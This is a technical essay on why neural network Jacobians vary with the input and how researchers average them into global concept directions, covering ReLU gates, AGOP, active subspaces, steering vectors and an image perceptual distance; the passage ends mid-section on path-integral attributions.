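# Input-dependent Jacobians and the problem of combining local linear maps into one global concept basis

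## Why a network has a different Jacobian at every input

A neural network turns one list of numbers into another. Its Jacobian is a matrix of partial derivatives, with one row per output number and one column per input number. Each entry is the rate at which that output number changes as that input number changes. Unlike the Jacobian of a linear function, which is the same everywhere, a neural network's Jacobian differs from input to input.

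The Jacobian's dependence on the input is a problem for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. Suppose a small push to a language model's internal state in some direction makes the model more likely to write about France. That direction is a fair candidate for the concept "France", but the Jacobian is different at the next sentence, so the same push may have a different effect there. Researchers usually want a concept basis, a fixed set of directions that each stand for one concept at every input. To get one from Jacobians, they have to combine many local matrices into a single object. Statisticians have long done this in regression, and others have since done it in image generators and language models. A recent example is the Jacobian lens of 2026, which replaces all the later layers of a language model with one averaged Jacobian. Whether the combined object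 is meaningful depends on why the local matrices differ and by how much.

### Activations and concept directions

Each layer of a network produces a vector of numbers, its activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, text enters as tokens (words or pieces of words). Each token position has one long vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts* (Yan, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes early states of this vector as lying close to the input token. A final matrix, the unembedding, converts the last state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. People look for concepts mostly in the states in between, which have no such ready translation.

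Interpretability researchers generally assume that a concept is a direction in the space of activations, an idea called the linear representation hypothesis. The classic example comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "queen" lies near the vector for "king" plus a fixed male-to-female vector. *Beyond Fixed Directions* (2026) states the assumption in testable form, as the claim that a given property has a single unit vector d such that the projection of the activation on d rises and falls with the presence of the property in the input. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) distinguishes a strong version, on which all the features a network uses are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. The strong version has clear counterexamples, such as the days of the week and months of the year, which lie on circles in GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B.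 The weak version is hard to refute, and the survey concludes that such a claim is well defined only for a stated model, layer, feature and dataset. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise treats the hypothesis as a useful approximation in some settings and not as a universal law.

A direction may also be good for reading a concept off an activation but useless for changing that concept. *Do vision models know that three is three?* (2026) points out that a linear classifier can separate pictures of three things from pictures of four even when no direction consistently moves a three towards a four. Jacobians are relevant to changing a concept because they measure how a change in the activation affects later parts of the network.

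### The local linear map

Let x be the activation of interest and f the part of the network between it and the output. Near x,

f(x + δ) = f(x) + J(x) δ + remainder, where J(x)ᵢⱼ = ∂fᵢ/∂xⱼ,

and the remainder shrinks faster than δ does. This is the first-order Taylor expansion, and the linear map it contains is the local linearization of f at x. How large δ may be depends on curvature. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, assume for each transformer layer that the remainder is at most ½L‖δ‖², where L limits how fast the Jacobian itself changes. Now take a step of length r along a unit vector v. Its first-order effect has size r‖J(x)v‖, so the error stays below a fraction ε of the effect as long as

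r ≤ 2ε‖J(x)v‖ / L.

The guaranteed range is therefore shortest for the directions with the weakest first-order effect. Such a direction may still have a considerable effect at a larger step, which we cannot tell from the Jacobian alone.

Steering, which means adding a vector to activations to change a model's behaviour, gives some idea of how this works in practice. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) reports that the effects are roughly linear for steering magnitudes between −1 and 1 and taper off beyond that range. Part of the tapering may come from the choice of output. The paper models steering as linear in the log odds of a concept, which makes it an S-shaped curve in probability, so the effect of the same steering vector can look linear in log odds but saturated in probability.

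### Gates that open and shut

The simplest network with a varying Jacobian has two layers of weights with a ReLU between them. A ReLU leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero:

f(x) = W₂ ReLU(W₁x + b₁) + b₂.

Let D(x) be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit whose entry in W₁x + b₁ is positive and a 0 for every other. Then ReLU(W₁x + b₁) is just D(x)(W₁x + b₁). If δ is too small to flip any unit, D(x + δ) = D(x), the biases drop out of the difference, and

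f(x + δ) − f(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁ δ, so that J(x) = W₂ D(x) W₁.

Training fixes W₁ and W₂, so the Jacobian J(x) depends on the input only through D(x), which records which gates are open. A gate is any part of a network whose input-dependent value scales or switches another signal. J(x) is a sum over the open gates, where gate i contributes a fixed matrix, column i of W₂ times row i of W₁. Two inputs have different Jacobians because they open different gates and so add up different subsets of these fixed matrices. In deeper networks, the chain rule multiplies such factors together, with one D and one W per layer, as *From Black-Box to White-Box* (2025) describes, so the number of possible combinations grows with depth.

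All inputs with the same pattern of open gates make up a region of input space, and *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) builds on the fact that the Jacobian is constant within each region. The boundaries lie where the input to some ReLU is exactly zero, and the Jacobian is generally undefined there. Inside a region the linearization has no error, so its usable radius is the distance to the nearest boundary. Two neighbouring regions can share the same linear map. *Reverse-Engineering Deep ReLU Networks* (2019) gives the example of a layer whose ReLUs all output zero, so that opening or shutting an earlier gate doesn't change the network's output.

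A small function shows what this does to the search for a global direction:

g(x₁, x₂) = (|x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂|) / 2.

Since |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z), four ReLUs suffice to build it. Four gates could in principle show sixteen patterns. Only four occur (boundaries aside), because the ReLUs come in opposite pairs and exactly one of each pair is open. The lines x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂ cut the plane into four wedges:

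- on the right, where x₁ > |x₂|, g = x₂ and the gradient is (0, 1);
- on the left, where x₁ < −|x₂|, g = −x₂ and the gradient is (0, −1);
- at the top, where x₂ > |x₁|, g = x₁ and the gradient is (1, 0);
- at the bottom, where x₂ < −|x₁|, g = −x₁ and the gradient is (−1, 0).

The function g is the smaller of |x₁| and |x₂|, with a plus sign if x₁ and x₂ have the same sign and a minus sign if they have opposite signs. Near (3, 1), g depends only on x₂, and the linearization is exact out to a distance of √2, where it reaches the line x₁ = x₂. Near (1, 3), g depends only on x₁.

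Suppose x₁ and x₂ are independent standard normal variables. Each wedge then has probability one quarter, and the four gradients sum to zero, so the mean gradient is (0, 0). A constant function has the same mean gradient, even though the gradient of g has length one at almost every point of the plane.

### Gates that turn gradually

Transformers mostly use smoother parts than ReLUs, and their Jacobians vary continuously. Many of these parts have the form f(x) = G(x)x, in which a matrix G, itself dependent on the input, multiplies the signal. The product rule then gives

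J(x)δ = G(x)δ + (change in G caused by δ) x.

For a ReLU, the second term is zero away from the boundaries, but for the components of a transformer it is generally nonzero. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) identifies the gate in each of these components. For example, the Swish activation is x multiplied by sigmoid(x), and its gate is sigmoid(x). Golden's method deliberately drops the second term, but the matrix still differs for every input sequence because G(x) remains.

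Attention, the operation that moves information between token positions in a transformer, is a weighted sum whose weights depend on the tokens. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives its derivative as a sum of three terms. One term holds the weights fixed and applies them to the change in each token. The other two account for changes in the weights, one due to the token that receives information and the other due to the tokens that supply it. Even the term with fixed weights differs between inputs, because the weights are computed from the input.

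Normalisation layers rescale a vector to a standard size. For the common variant RMSNorm, applied to a vector y with m entries, *A Geometric Analysis of Sign-Magnitude Asymmetry in a ReLU + RMSNorm Block* (2026) derives the Jacobian

(√m / ‖y‖)(I − ŷŷᵀ), where ŷ = y/‖y‖.

A perturbation δ has less effect when the activation y has a larger norm, and a perturbation parallel to y has no first-order effect. The first-order effect grows as ‖δ‖/‖y‖ and the second-order error grows as ‖δ‖²/‖y‖², so the accuracy of the linear approximation depends on the size of δ relative to y. A perturbation that is small for one token may therefore be large for another.

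Part of a transformer's Jacobian is the same at every input. Each block adds its result to the residual stream, so its Jacobian is the identity matrix plus a term that varies with the input, and the Jacobian of the whole stack is the product of these sums. *Transforming Rank* (Everett, 2026) expands this product into paths, each passing through some blocks and skipping the rest. In untrained, pre-normalised residual networks without attention, the paths that skip most blocks account for most of the magnitude. If trained language models behave similarly, much of what their Jacobians at different inputs have in common is the identity, which is not evidence for any concept.

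Could a network be built to have the same Jacobian everywhere? Only by giving up what makes it a network. If J(x) equals one matrix J at every point, then integrating along the straight line from 0 to x gives

f(x) = f(0) + ∫₀¹ J(tx) x dt = f(0) + Jx,

so f is affine, a linear map plus a constant. Conversely, every affine map has a constant Jacobian. The variation from input to input is the nonlinearity itself, and it would be a mistake to treat it as measurement noise around some true matrix that a large enough sample will recover.

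### Singular vectors, and why they do not average

A single Jacobian yields a list of directions through its singular value decomposition:

J = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …, with σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ … ≥ 0.

The input directions vᵢ are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions uᵢ. A unit step along vᵢ moves the output by σᵢ along uᵢ. Often only a few singular values are clearly above zero. In an image classifier trained on the CIFAR-10 dataset, with 3,072 input dimensions, *Neural Expansion* (2026) typically found only 10 to 15. At any one image, the measured representation therefore hardly responds to most small changes. The few remaining directions look like candidates for concepts, and one might also think of computing them at a thousand inputs and averaging the leading vectors.

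Averaging singular vectors across inputs does not work, most simply because the sign of each pair is arbitrary. Since uvᵀ = (−u)(−v)ᵀ, a program may return either pair, and v and −v average to zero. In the left wedge of g, for example, the Jacobian (0, −1) can be written as 1 · (0, −1) or as −1 · (0, 1). The minus sign is a property of g, but the software chooses arbitrarily which factor carries it. Averaged singular vectors can therefore vanish because of these choices alone, whereas the mean gradient of g vanishes because real, opposite effects cancel.

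The order of the singular vectors is no more reliable. The diagonal matrices with entries (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01) are almost identical, yet their first singular vectors are perpendicular. In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) produce the same swap in a model that tracks two independent hidden variables. As they make one variable more persistent, its singular value rises, and when it exceeds the other's, the leading direction jumps to that variable. They also use Wedin's theorem, a standard result that limits such jumps. If a matrix changes by an amount of size e, and its k-th singular value exceeds the next by a gap Δ larger than e, then the sine of the largest angle between the old and new spans of the first k input directions is at most e/(Δ − e). In the diagonal example, the gap is no larger than the change, so the theorem gives no bound.

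When two singular values are exactly equal, their individual singular vectors have no meaning, since any perpendicular pair in the plane they span works equally well. Near-ties are expected late in a transformer because, as Ostrow and colleagues note, the Jacobian there gets closer and closer to the identity matrix, whose singular values are all equal.

The usual remedy is to compare the subspaces that the input directions span. If the columns of V are the first k input directions, the projector P = VVᵀ doesn't depend on their signs or order. Ties among the first k singular values don't affect P either, but a tie between the k-th and the next makes P ambiguous. The Frobenius distance between two such projectors is √(2 Σ sin²θᵢ), where the θᵢ are the principal angles between the two subspaces.

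Skifstad and colleagues compared 50 sampled Jacobians at each layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B, using a related score that is weighted by singular values and runs from 0 to 1. For unrelated prompts, similarity reached about 0.8 in early and late layers but was weaker in the middle layers. For prompts about a single concept, "cloud", the Jacobians agreed more consistently, with scores around 0.5 in the middle layers. These results are only partly encouraging. Each Jacobian covers one block, including its identity path, and differences can compound over many blocks. The score also uses only the output directions and singular values, so two matrices could score 1 while responding to quite different inputs. Finally, agreement is weakest in the middle layers, where Lee and colleagues report that probing and steering for sentiment work best.

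### Ways of combining many Jacobians

An aggregate is any single object computed from many Jacobians. Most aggregates need a reference distribution, which is a choice of inputs, token positions and weights. Below, E stands for the average over this distribution.

- The mean Jacobian is E[J(x)]. It keeps signs, so opposite effects cancel.
- The second-moment matrix is E[J(x)ᵀJ(x)], which for a single output is the average gradient outer product. Nothing cancels in it, because its value along a unit vector v is the average of ‖J(x)v‖², but it holds no trace of whether a push raised or lowered the output.
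- The path integral is ∫₀¹ J(a + t(b − a)) dt, for two chosen inputs a and b. Multiplied by b − a, it gives f(b) − f(a) exactly.
- Grouping computes E[J(x) | x in group c], one mean for each set of inputs with similar Jacobians, and so ends with several matrices.
- Averaging of subspaces takes E[V(x)V(x)ᵀ], with V(x) as in the projector above, and then the leading eigenvectors of the result. The sizes of the singular values drop out, except in deciding which directions enter.

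An aggregate of matrices may not resemble any of the matrices it combines. Ostrow and colleagues construct a set of matrices with the same input directions, output directions and steeply falling singular values, but randomly assign the values to the directions in each matrix. Every matrix has a clear first direction. However, the singular values of their mean converge to a common value as the number of matrices grows, so no direction stands out.

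The second-moment matrix is also used outside language. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (2026) averages JᵀJ over 8,000 particle-physics events, which gives more weight to events where the output is more sensitive. It takes the eigenvectors as directions and keeps only those that replicate on an independent set of events. Replication guards against directions that appear by chance in one sample, but it does not establish that a push along a surviving direction does the same thing at each event, because squaring the Jacobian removes that information.

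A global concept basis would also need each of its directions v to have a single effect w, with J(x)v ≈ w even at inputs that were not used to choose v. No direction meets this requirement for g, even though two directions are enough to describe all of its gradients. Moving along (a, b) changes the output at the rates b, −b, a and −a in the four wedges, and these rates are equal only if a and b are both zero.

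A fixed direction can also fail when one only reads a concept from an activation. Lee and colleagues describe an experiment by Nanda and colleagues on a small transformer trained on the moves of Othello games. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move reached 99 per cent. The players normally alternate, so the direction for "mine" stands for black at one move and for white at the next. A fixed direction for "black" therefore fails for much the same reason as a fixed direction for g, but in this case using "mine" as the concept instead solved the problem.

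## Averaging gradients and their outer products in regression

The theory of averaged derivatives is firmest in regression, which estimates how an outcome depends on measured inputs. There, one can assume a form for the unknown function and prove whether the average recovers it. The econometrician Thomas Stoker proposed average derivative estimation in 1986. It estimates E[∇f(x)], the mean Jacobian of a function f with a single output. If f(x) is a household's expected spending on food, given its income, its size and the prices it pays, then E[∇f(x)] gives the average effect on that spending of a small change in each input, even when f is not linear.

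We observe neither f nor its gradient, however. We have only noisy outcomes at scattered inputs, and differentiating a curve fitted to them amplifies the noise. Integration by parts avoids this by moving the derivative from f to the density of the inputs.

### Stein's identity

Take one input with probability density p. Then

E[f′(x)] = ∫ f′(x) p(x) dx = −∫ f(x) p′(x) dx,

as long as f(x)p(x) goes to zero at both ends, so that no boundary term remains. Since p′ = p · (log p)′, the last integral is again an average over the inputs. Statisticians call the vector s(x) = ∇ log p(x) the score, and it points towards regions where inputs are denser. Repeating the step for every output and every input coordinate gives Stein's identity,

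E[J(x)] = −E[f(x) s(x)ᵀ].

The right-hand side doesn't contain a derivative of f, so one can estimate it by estimating the density of the inputs, computing its score s(x) and averaging the observed outcomes with weights −s(x). The identity still holds if f has kinks, as a ReLU network does, but not if f has jumps. For example, the derivative of a step function is zero everywhere except at its jumps, so its mean derivative is zero, but the right-hand side is not.

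For Gaussian inputs with mean μ and covariance Σ, the score is −Σ⁻¹(x − μ), and the identity becomes

E[J(x)] = E[f(x)(x − μ)ᵀ] Σ⁻¹ = Cov(f(x), x) Σ⁻¹.

This is the least-squares slope, the matrix W that minimises E‖f(x) − Wx − c‖² over W and c. The mean Jacobian is therefore the same matrix we would get by fitting one linear map, plus a constant, to f across all inputs. Even this best linear fit may be poor. For the four-wedge function g, the mean Jacobian is zero, so the fitted map is a constant.

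Yan and colleagues, who use the identity to explain the J-lens, also derive the discrepancy for non-Gaussian densities. Let r(x) be the difference between the true score and the Gaussian formula. The least-squares slope is then the mean Jacobian plus E[(f(x) − E[f(x)]) r(x)ᵀ]. The extra term vanishes if the inputs are Gaussian or f is linear. To see a case where it doesn't, let f(x) = x³ and let x have mean 0 and variance 1. The mean derivative is 3E[x²] = 3 whatever the density. The least-squares slope is E[x⁴], which is 3 for a normal distribution but 4.2 for the heavier-tailed logistic distribution, because a few extreme inputs make the fitted line steeper.

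### One direction behind a curve

Average derivatives are most useful when the inputs affect the outcome only through one weighted sum:

f(x) = φ(b·x).

Here b is a fixed vector of weights and φ is an unknown curve. Every gradient is φ′(b·x) b, a multiple of the same vector, so

E[∇f(x)] = E[φ′(b·x)] b.

The mean gradient thus recovers the direction of b even when φ is unknown, but not the length of b, since doubling b and halving the argument of φ leaves f unchanged. If φ is strictly increasing, E[φ′] is positive, so the method works.

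The method fails when E[φ′] is zero. The standard example is an even φ, where φ(−z) = φ(z), with b·x distributed symmetrically around zero. The slopes at z and −z are then opposite and equally likely, so they cancel on average. Other functions can fail too. For example, φ(z) = z³ − 3z is odd, but its mean derivative is 3E[z²] − 3 = 0 when z is standard normal.

The function f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² has gradient (2x₁, 0). If x₁ has mean 0, the mean gradient is (0, 0), as it would be if f depended on neither input. If x₁ has mean μ, the mean gradient is (2μ, 0), so changing μ from 1 to −1 reverses the sign of the mean gradient even though f stays the same. A nonzero mean gradient can also hide local gradients of the opposite sign. If x₁ is normal with mean 1 and variance 1, the mean gradient is (2, 0), but about 16 per cent of inputs have a negative x₁, and there a small increase in x₁ lowers the output.

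Squaring before averaging prevents this cancellation. For f(x) = φ(b·x), the average gradient outer product is E[φ′(b·x)²] bbᵀ. Unless φ′ is zero at almost every input, this matrix has one nonzero eigenvalue, and the corresponding eigenvector points along b. For f(x) = x₁², where x₁ has mean μ and variance σ², the only nonzero entry is 4(μ² + σ²), which stays positive when μ is zero.

### From a direction to a subspace

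Squaring also handles functions that depend on several weighted sums at once. Let f(x) = φ(Bx), where B has k rows. By the chain rule J(x) = Jφ(Bx) B, with Jφ the Jacobian of φ, so

E[JᵀJ] = Bᵀ E[JφᵀJφ] B.

Multiplying any vector by this matrix gives a linear combination of the rows of B, so the matrix's eigenvectors with nonzero eigenvalues lie in the span of those rows. If the k × k matrix in the middle is invertible, these eigenvectors span the whole subspace. The mean gradient of a single-output function also lies in this subspace, but it is a single vector and cannot span more than one dimension.

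The converse justifies speaking of a global subspace. Suppose vᵀE[JᵀJ]v = 0 for some direction v. The left side is the average of ‖J(x)v‖² over the reference distribution. Since squares can't be negative, their average is zero only if J(x)v = 0 at almost every input, however much the Jacobians differ otherwise. A zero in the mean Jacobian doesn't support this conclusion, as the example of x₁² shows.

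A short calculation relates the second-moment matrix to the mean Jacobian. Write J̄ for the mean Jacobian and J = J̄ + D, where D averages to zero. In the expansion of JᵀJ, the two cross terms contain D once each and vanish on averaging, so

E[JᵀJ] = J̄ᵀJ̄ + E[(J − J̄)ᵀ(J − J̄)].

Along a unit vector v, the mean squared effect is the square of the mean effect plus the variance of the effect. A large value may therefore come from a push that has the same effect everywhere, opposite effects in different places, or a mixture of the two. For example, with standard normal inputs, the functions x₁² and 2x₁ have the same second-moment matrix, with 4 in the top-left entry and zeros elsewhere. Yet a small push along x₁ always raises 2x₁, while it raises x₁² at only half the inputs. Distinguishing the two functions also requires J̄, which can be computed from the same sampled Jacobians.

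The second-moment matrix of g's gradients is half the identity, since half of them are ±(1, 0) and half are ±(0, 1). If g took its two inputs from an activation with a thousand coordinates, the matrix would identify the plane of those two inputs. Within that plane, every direction has the same eigenvalue, ½, so any perpendicular pair can serve as eigenvectors. But some axes describe g better than others. Let u and w be the coordinates along the two diagonals, so that g = (|u| − |w|)/√2. Then u alone explains half the variance of g, while x₁ alone explains none, because x₂ is as likely to be positive as negative.

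Changing the input distribution can also create axes where there were none. If x₁ has a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, the entries for x₁ and x₂ become about 0.20 and 0.80, and x₂ becomes the leading direction even though the function has not changed.

### Active subspaces

Most functions change at least slightly in every direction, so the eigenvalues for unimportant directions are small rather than zero. Engineers meet this problem when they replace a slow simulation with a faster approximation in fewer variables. *Active subspace methods in theory and practice* (Constantine, Dow and Wang, 2013) gives the example exp(0.7x₁ + 0.3x₂). Ranking the inputs separately makes x₁ look more important, but the function has one relevant direction, (0.7, 0.3), and is constant at right angles to it. The paper's main application is a differential equation with 100 random parameters.

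Their procedure draws inputs from a chosen density, computes a gradient at each and averages the outer products. Each eigenvalue λᵢ of the resulting matrix is the mean squared derivative along its eigenvector. The span of the first n eigenvectors is the active subspace. Constantine and colleagues then approximate f(x) by F(x), the average of f over all inputs with the same coordinates in that subspace, and prove that

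E[(f − F)²] ≤ C (λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ),

where m is the number of inputs. To see why, hold the active coordinates fixed. The difference f − F then averages to zero over the remaining coordinates. A Poincaré inequality limits the variance of such a function to a constant C times its mean squared gradient. Averaging over the active coordinates turns this mean squared gradient into the sum of the discarded eigenvalues.

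The constant depends on the density and is 1 for a standard normal distribution. For g with one of the original axes discarded, the bound is therefore ½, and the actual error is 1 − 2/π, about 0.36. *Generalized bounds for active subspaces* (2019) studies which densities allow the same constant for every subspace, so that a user can choose the density without regard to f.

Without such a constant, small eigenvalues don't guarantee that f varies little. If the inputs form two tight clusters of equal size, and f is 0 on one and 1 on the other and rises only in the nearly empty gap between them, then almost every sampled gradient is zero, but the variance of f is about 1/4. The activations of a classification network might well form clusters like these.

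A finite sample adds another error. *Computing active subspaces with Monte Carlo* (2014) finds that the error in the estimated subspace is inversely proportional to the gap between the last eigenvalue kept and the first one dropped. A plane can therefore be easier to estimate than a line: for g among many irrelevant coordinates, the gap after the second eigenvalue is ½ and the gap after the first is zero. Constantine and colleagues also bound the damage. If the estimated eigenvectors are off by at most ε, the mean squared error is at most

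C (ε √(λ₁ + … + λₙ) + √(λₙ₊₁ + … + λₘ))².

The retained eigenvalues now appear in the bound because a tilted subspace loses some of the strong directions too. The authors also warn that if f varies only in a small part of the input space, the sampled gradients may miss the directions that matter. An aggregate could likewise miss a concept that rarely occurs in the reference text.

### Recursive feature machines

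In machine learning, the averaged gradients are usually those of a trained predictor. *Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* (2026) traces the average gradient outer product (AGOP) to work by Härdle and Stoker in 1989. Radhakrishnan, Beaglehole, Belkin and colleagues proposed in *Mechanism of feature learning in deep fully connected networks and kernel machines* (2022) that the AGOP also describes what a network learns. They compared it with WᵀW, where W holds a layer's trained weights. On four tasks that involved classifying celebrity photographs, the correlation between the two matrices exceeded 0.97 in the first layer.

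The algebra above explains part of this agreement. A network whose first layer is W has the form φ(Wx), so its AGOP is WᵀAW for some matrix A, and both WᵀAW and WᵀW map to zero any direction that W maps to zero. Empirically, the two matrices remain similar even though A depends on all the later layers and on the inputs.

If the AGOP captures the learned features, one can use it to add feature learning to models that lack it. Radhakrishnan and colleagues did this with kernel machines, which predict an outcome from the similarity of a new input to each training input. Their recursive feature machine starts with similarity based on ordinary distance. After fitting the predictor, it computes the AGOP, M, and in the next round measures the distance between inputs x and z as √((x − z)ᵀM(x − z)). Differences along directions that strongly affect the prediction then count for more, and a few repetitions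 concentrate the predictor on those directions. Because each round's weights depend on the previous fit, a direction that the first fit overlooks may lose weight.

*Exact Dynamics and Finite-Sample Trajectory Recovery of Linear Recursive Feature Machines* describes the repeated updates exactly for linear predictors. Later updates preserve the subspace and only change the weights of the directions within it. However, a linear predictor has the same Jacobian at every input, so its average gradient outer product is an average of identical matrices. The theory therefore leaves open how the recursion behaves when gradients conflict.

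### Concept directions from labelled prompts

The same group has since used recursive feature machines to look for concepts in language models. In *Toward universal steering and monitoring of AI models* (2025), published in *Science* in February 2026, Beaglehole, Radhakrishnan, Boix-Adserà and Belkin extracted directions for 512 concepts in five classes: fears, moods, attachments to places, personas and fields of expertise. According to UC San Diego's *A New Method to Steer AI Output Uncovers Vulnerabilities and Potential Improvements*, extracting a concept took fewer than 500 training samples and less than a minute on one A100 GPU. The team used open models such as Llama and DeepSeek, found newer and larger ones easier to steer, and could not test closed models.

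Davarmanesh, Wilson and Radhakrishnan (2026) describe the procedure in *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning*. They start from 400 general statements, such as "Life is what you make of it", and ask the model for its thoughts on each. Half of the prompts begin with an instruction that activates the concept, for example to play someone afraid of marriage. At every block of the model, they record the activation at one token position and train a recursive feature machine to predict whether the instruction was present. They use the top eigenvector of its AGOP as the concept vector for that block, and steer with a multiple of this vector at all token positions.

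These gradients come from the small predictor, and the calculation never uses the language model's own Jacobian. The eigenvector is the direction along which the predictor's guess about the instruction changes most, on average over the labelled prompts. Only a steering experiment can show whether a push along this direction changes what the language model writes. The eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so one has to use the labels to determine which way adds the concept.

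*Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) considers this eigenvector alongside two simpler candidates, the difference between the mean activations of the two groups and the weight vector of a logistic regression. Logistic regression is a special case of the single weighted sum. Its prediction is σ(w·h), where h is the activation and σ is a rising S-shaped curve, so every gradient is a multiple of w and the top eigenvector of its AGOP is w. A recursive feature machine fits a different predictor, so its top eigenvector may differ from w. If that predictor responds to several directions, using only the top eigenvector discards the others.

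The steering results depend heavily on which token the activations come from. Davarmanesh and colleagues repeated the 512-concept benchmark on Llama-3.1-8B, each time taking the training activations from a different token at the end of the prompt. Two of these tokens mark the start and end of the header of the assistant's turn. They also tried choosing the token separately at each block, based on how strongly it attends to the added instruction.

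| Concept class | Opening marker | Closing marker | Chosen by attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fears | 74.5% | 10.3% | 72.7% |
| Places | 76.7% | 20.0% | 77.9% |
| Personas | 46.4% | 62.5% | 62.7% |
| Expertise | 36.3% | 54.7% | 78.6% |
| Moods | 72.5% | 99.0% | 99.0% |
| Average | 61.3% | 49.3% | 78.2% |

The percentages are the shares of concepts that the model could be steered towards. The earlier work used the closing marker, and most fears seemed impossible to steer towards from there. Moving to the opening marker fixed most of the fears but made steering towards moods less successful. The success rate reached about 95 per cent after also replacing the yes-or-no labels with the amount of attention to the instruction and selecting the blocks at which to steer.

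Success on this benchmark is evidence that steering with a fixed vector can have a similar effect on different prompts, which we could not conclude from an eigenvector alone. It is weaker evidence for the AGOP in particular. Davarmanesh and colleagues saw similar gains from choosing the token by attention when they extracted the vectors by linear regression, logistic regression, difference of means or principal component analysis. Much of the improvement therefore came from choosing better activations, regardless of the method used to extract a direction from them.

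### Squared sensitivities of an image encoder

*JLD* (Saini, Adsumilli and Bovik, 2026) averages the Jacobians of the network itself to build a perceptual distance, a number that measures how different two images look to a person. The network is DINOv2-S, an image encoder trained without human quality ratings, which divides an image into square patches and gives each a vector of 384 numbers. After the first of its twelve blocks, these vectors still hold fine local detail, but many changes in them hardly affect the encoder's final output. *JLD* therefore keeps the early vectors and uses the Jacobian of the output to decide which directions in them should count.

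For each patch they need JᵀJ, where J maps a small change in the patch's early vector to a change in the output. Computing J in full would take one backward pass through the network per output number. They instead draw a random vector z with independent standard normal entries and compute Jᵀz, which takes one backward pass for all patches together. Since E[zzᵀ] is the identity,

E[(Jᵀz)(Jᵀz)ᵀ] = Jᵀ E[zzᵀ] J = JᵀJ,

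so the average over many random vectors converges to the right matrix. They use 100 unlabelled photographs, four crops from each and eight random vectors per crop, and the whole fit takes about 35 seconds on one A100. They then keep the leading 64 of the 384 eigenvectors, which account for 76.5 per cent of the total squared sensitivity. They call the resulting projection a Jacobian lens, although it is a different object from the J-lens for language models, which uses the mean Jacobian.

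To compare two images, they project the difference between corresponding patch vectors onto the 64 directions and take the root mean square over patches. A distance suits the second-moment matrix because it needs no signs and does not change when the axes are rotated within the 64-dimensional subspace. Weighting the 64 directions equally agreed better with human ratings than weighting all directions by the averaged matrix. In one example, JPEG compression and colour noise cause almost the same pixel error, but people find the compressed image far worse. The projection keeps 14.3 per cent of the squared change in the patch vectors from compression, but only 6.4 per cent of the squared change from noise.

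An ablation over four databases of human ratings separates the effect of the chosen directions from that of having fewer of them. The scores are mean rank correlations with the ratings:

- all 384 directions: 0.772
- 64 random directions: 0.772
- the 64 leading principal components of the patch vectors: 0.851
- the 64 leading eigenvectors of the second-moment matrix: 0.905

Blurring the colour channels first raises the last figure to 0.911, and adding a term for the change in the encoder's final output raises it to 0.926. The best of the 15 competing distances reached 0.915. The comparison with principal components is the most informative because it tests directions in which the vectors vary against directions that affect the output.

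The fit uses no human ratings, but Saini and colleagues used ratings from two of the databases to choose among 245 configurations, and a third database influenced the colour filter. On the two test sets not used to choose the configuration, their distance came second, with 0.964 against 0.965 on one and 0.892 against 0.900 on the other. On a further database of restored and computer-generated images, it scored 0.624, well below the 0.759 of DreamSim, a distance trained on human judgements.

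The subspace depends little on which photographs are used to fit it. Saini and colleagues measure overlap on a scale where identical subspaces score 1 and random ones about 0.17. Fits to separate halves of the 100 photographs overlapped the full fit by 0.94 to 0.96, and a fit to ten photographs overlapped it by 0.88. Fits to a single photograph had a median overlap of 0.72 with the full fit, so the encoder's Jacobians at different photographs share much of their leading subspace. The choice of output mattered more, since measuring sensitivity at the next block instead of at the end of the network cut the overlap to 0.51.

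All 100 photographs come from DIV2K, a collection made for research on sharpening low-resolution images, and none were deliberately distorted. The agreement between halves is therefore evidence about other samples from the same collection, but little evidence about medical scans or drawings. The matrix also omits the products between patches, so it describes a change to one patch at a time, whereas blur or compression alters all patches together. Still, the ratings suggest that the directions carry over to common distortions of photographs. For a new kind of image, Saini and colleagues recommend refitting on about 100 representative examples.

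## Integrating the Jacobian along a path

Averaging Jacobians over a sample describes how small changes affect the output at typical inputs. But one often wants to explain a large difference in output between two particular inputs, such as why a classifier scores a photograph of a boat much higher than a black image. Integrating the Jacobian along a path from one input to the other gives this difference exactly. The difficulty is deciding how much of it to credit to each input coordinate.

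### Exact for large changes

Let γ(t) trace a path from x′ at t = 0 to x at t = 1. In a short time dt, the input moves by γ′(t) dt and the output moves, to first order, by J(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt. As the steps get smaller, the errors vanish from the sum:

f(x) − f(x′) = ∫₀¹ J(γ(t)) γ′(t) dt.

On a straight line, γ′(t) always equals x − x′ and can move outside the integral:

f(x) − f(x′) = M (x − x′), where M = ∫₀¹ J(x′ + t(x − x′)) dt.

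M is a mean Jacobian whose reference distribution is uniform over the line segment between the two inputs.

The four-wedge function g equals 1 at both (3, 1) and (1, 3). Its Jacobian at (3, 1) is (0, 1), which gives a predicted rise of 2 when applied to the displacement (−2, 2). Halfway along the straight line between the points, where x₁ = x₂, the gradient switches to (1, 0). The average Jacobian along the line is therefore M = (½, ½), and M(x − x′) = −1 + 1 = 0, which is the actual change in g.

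However, the equation does not determine M uniquely, because M plus any matrix that maps x − x′ to zero is also a solution. So the fact that M reproduces the total change is not evidence that its individual entries are meaningful.

### The same total, divided differently

For a single output, one can split the integral into one term per input coordinate:

Aᵢ = ∫₀¹ (∂f/∂xᵢ)(γ(t)) γᵢ′(t) dt.
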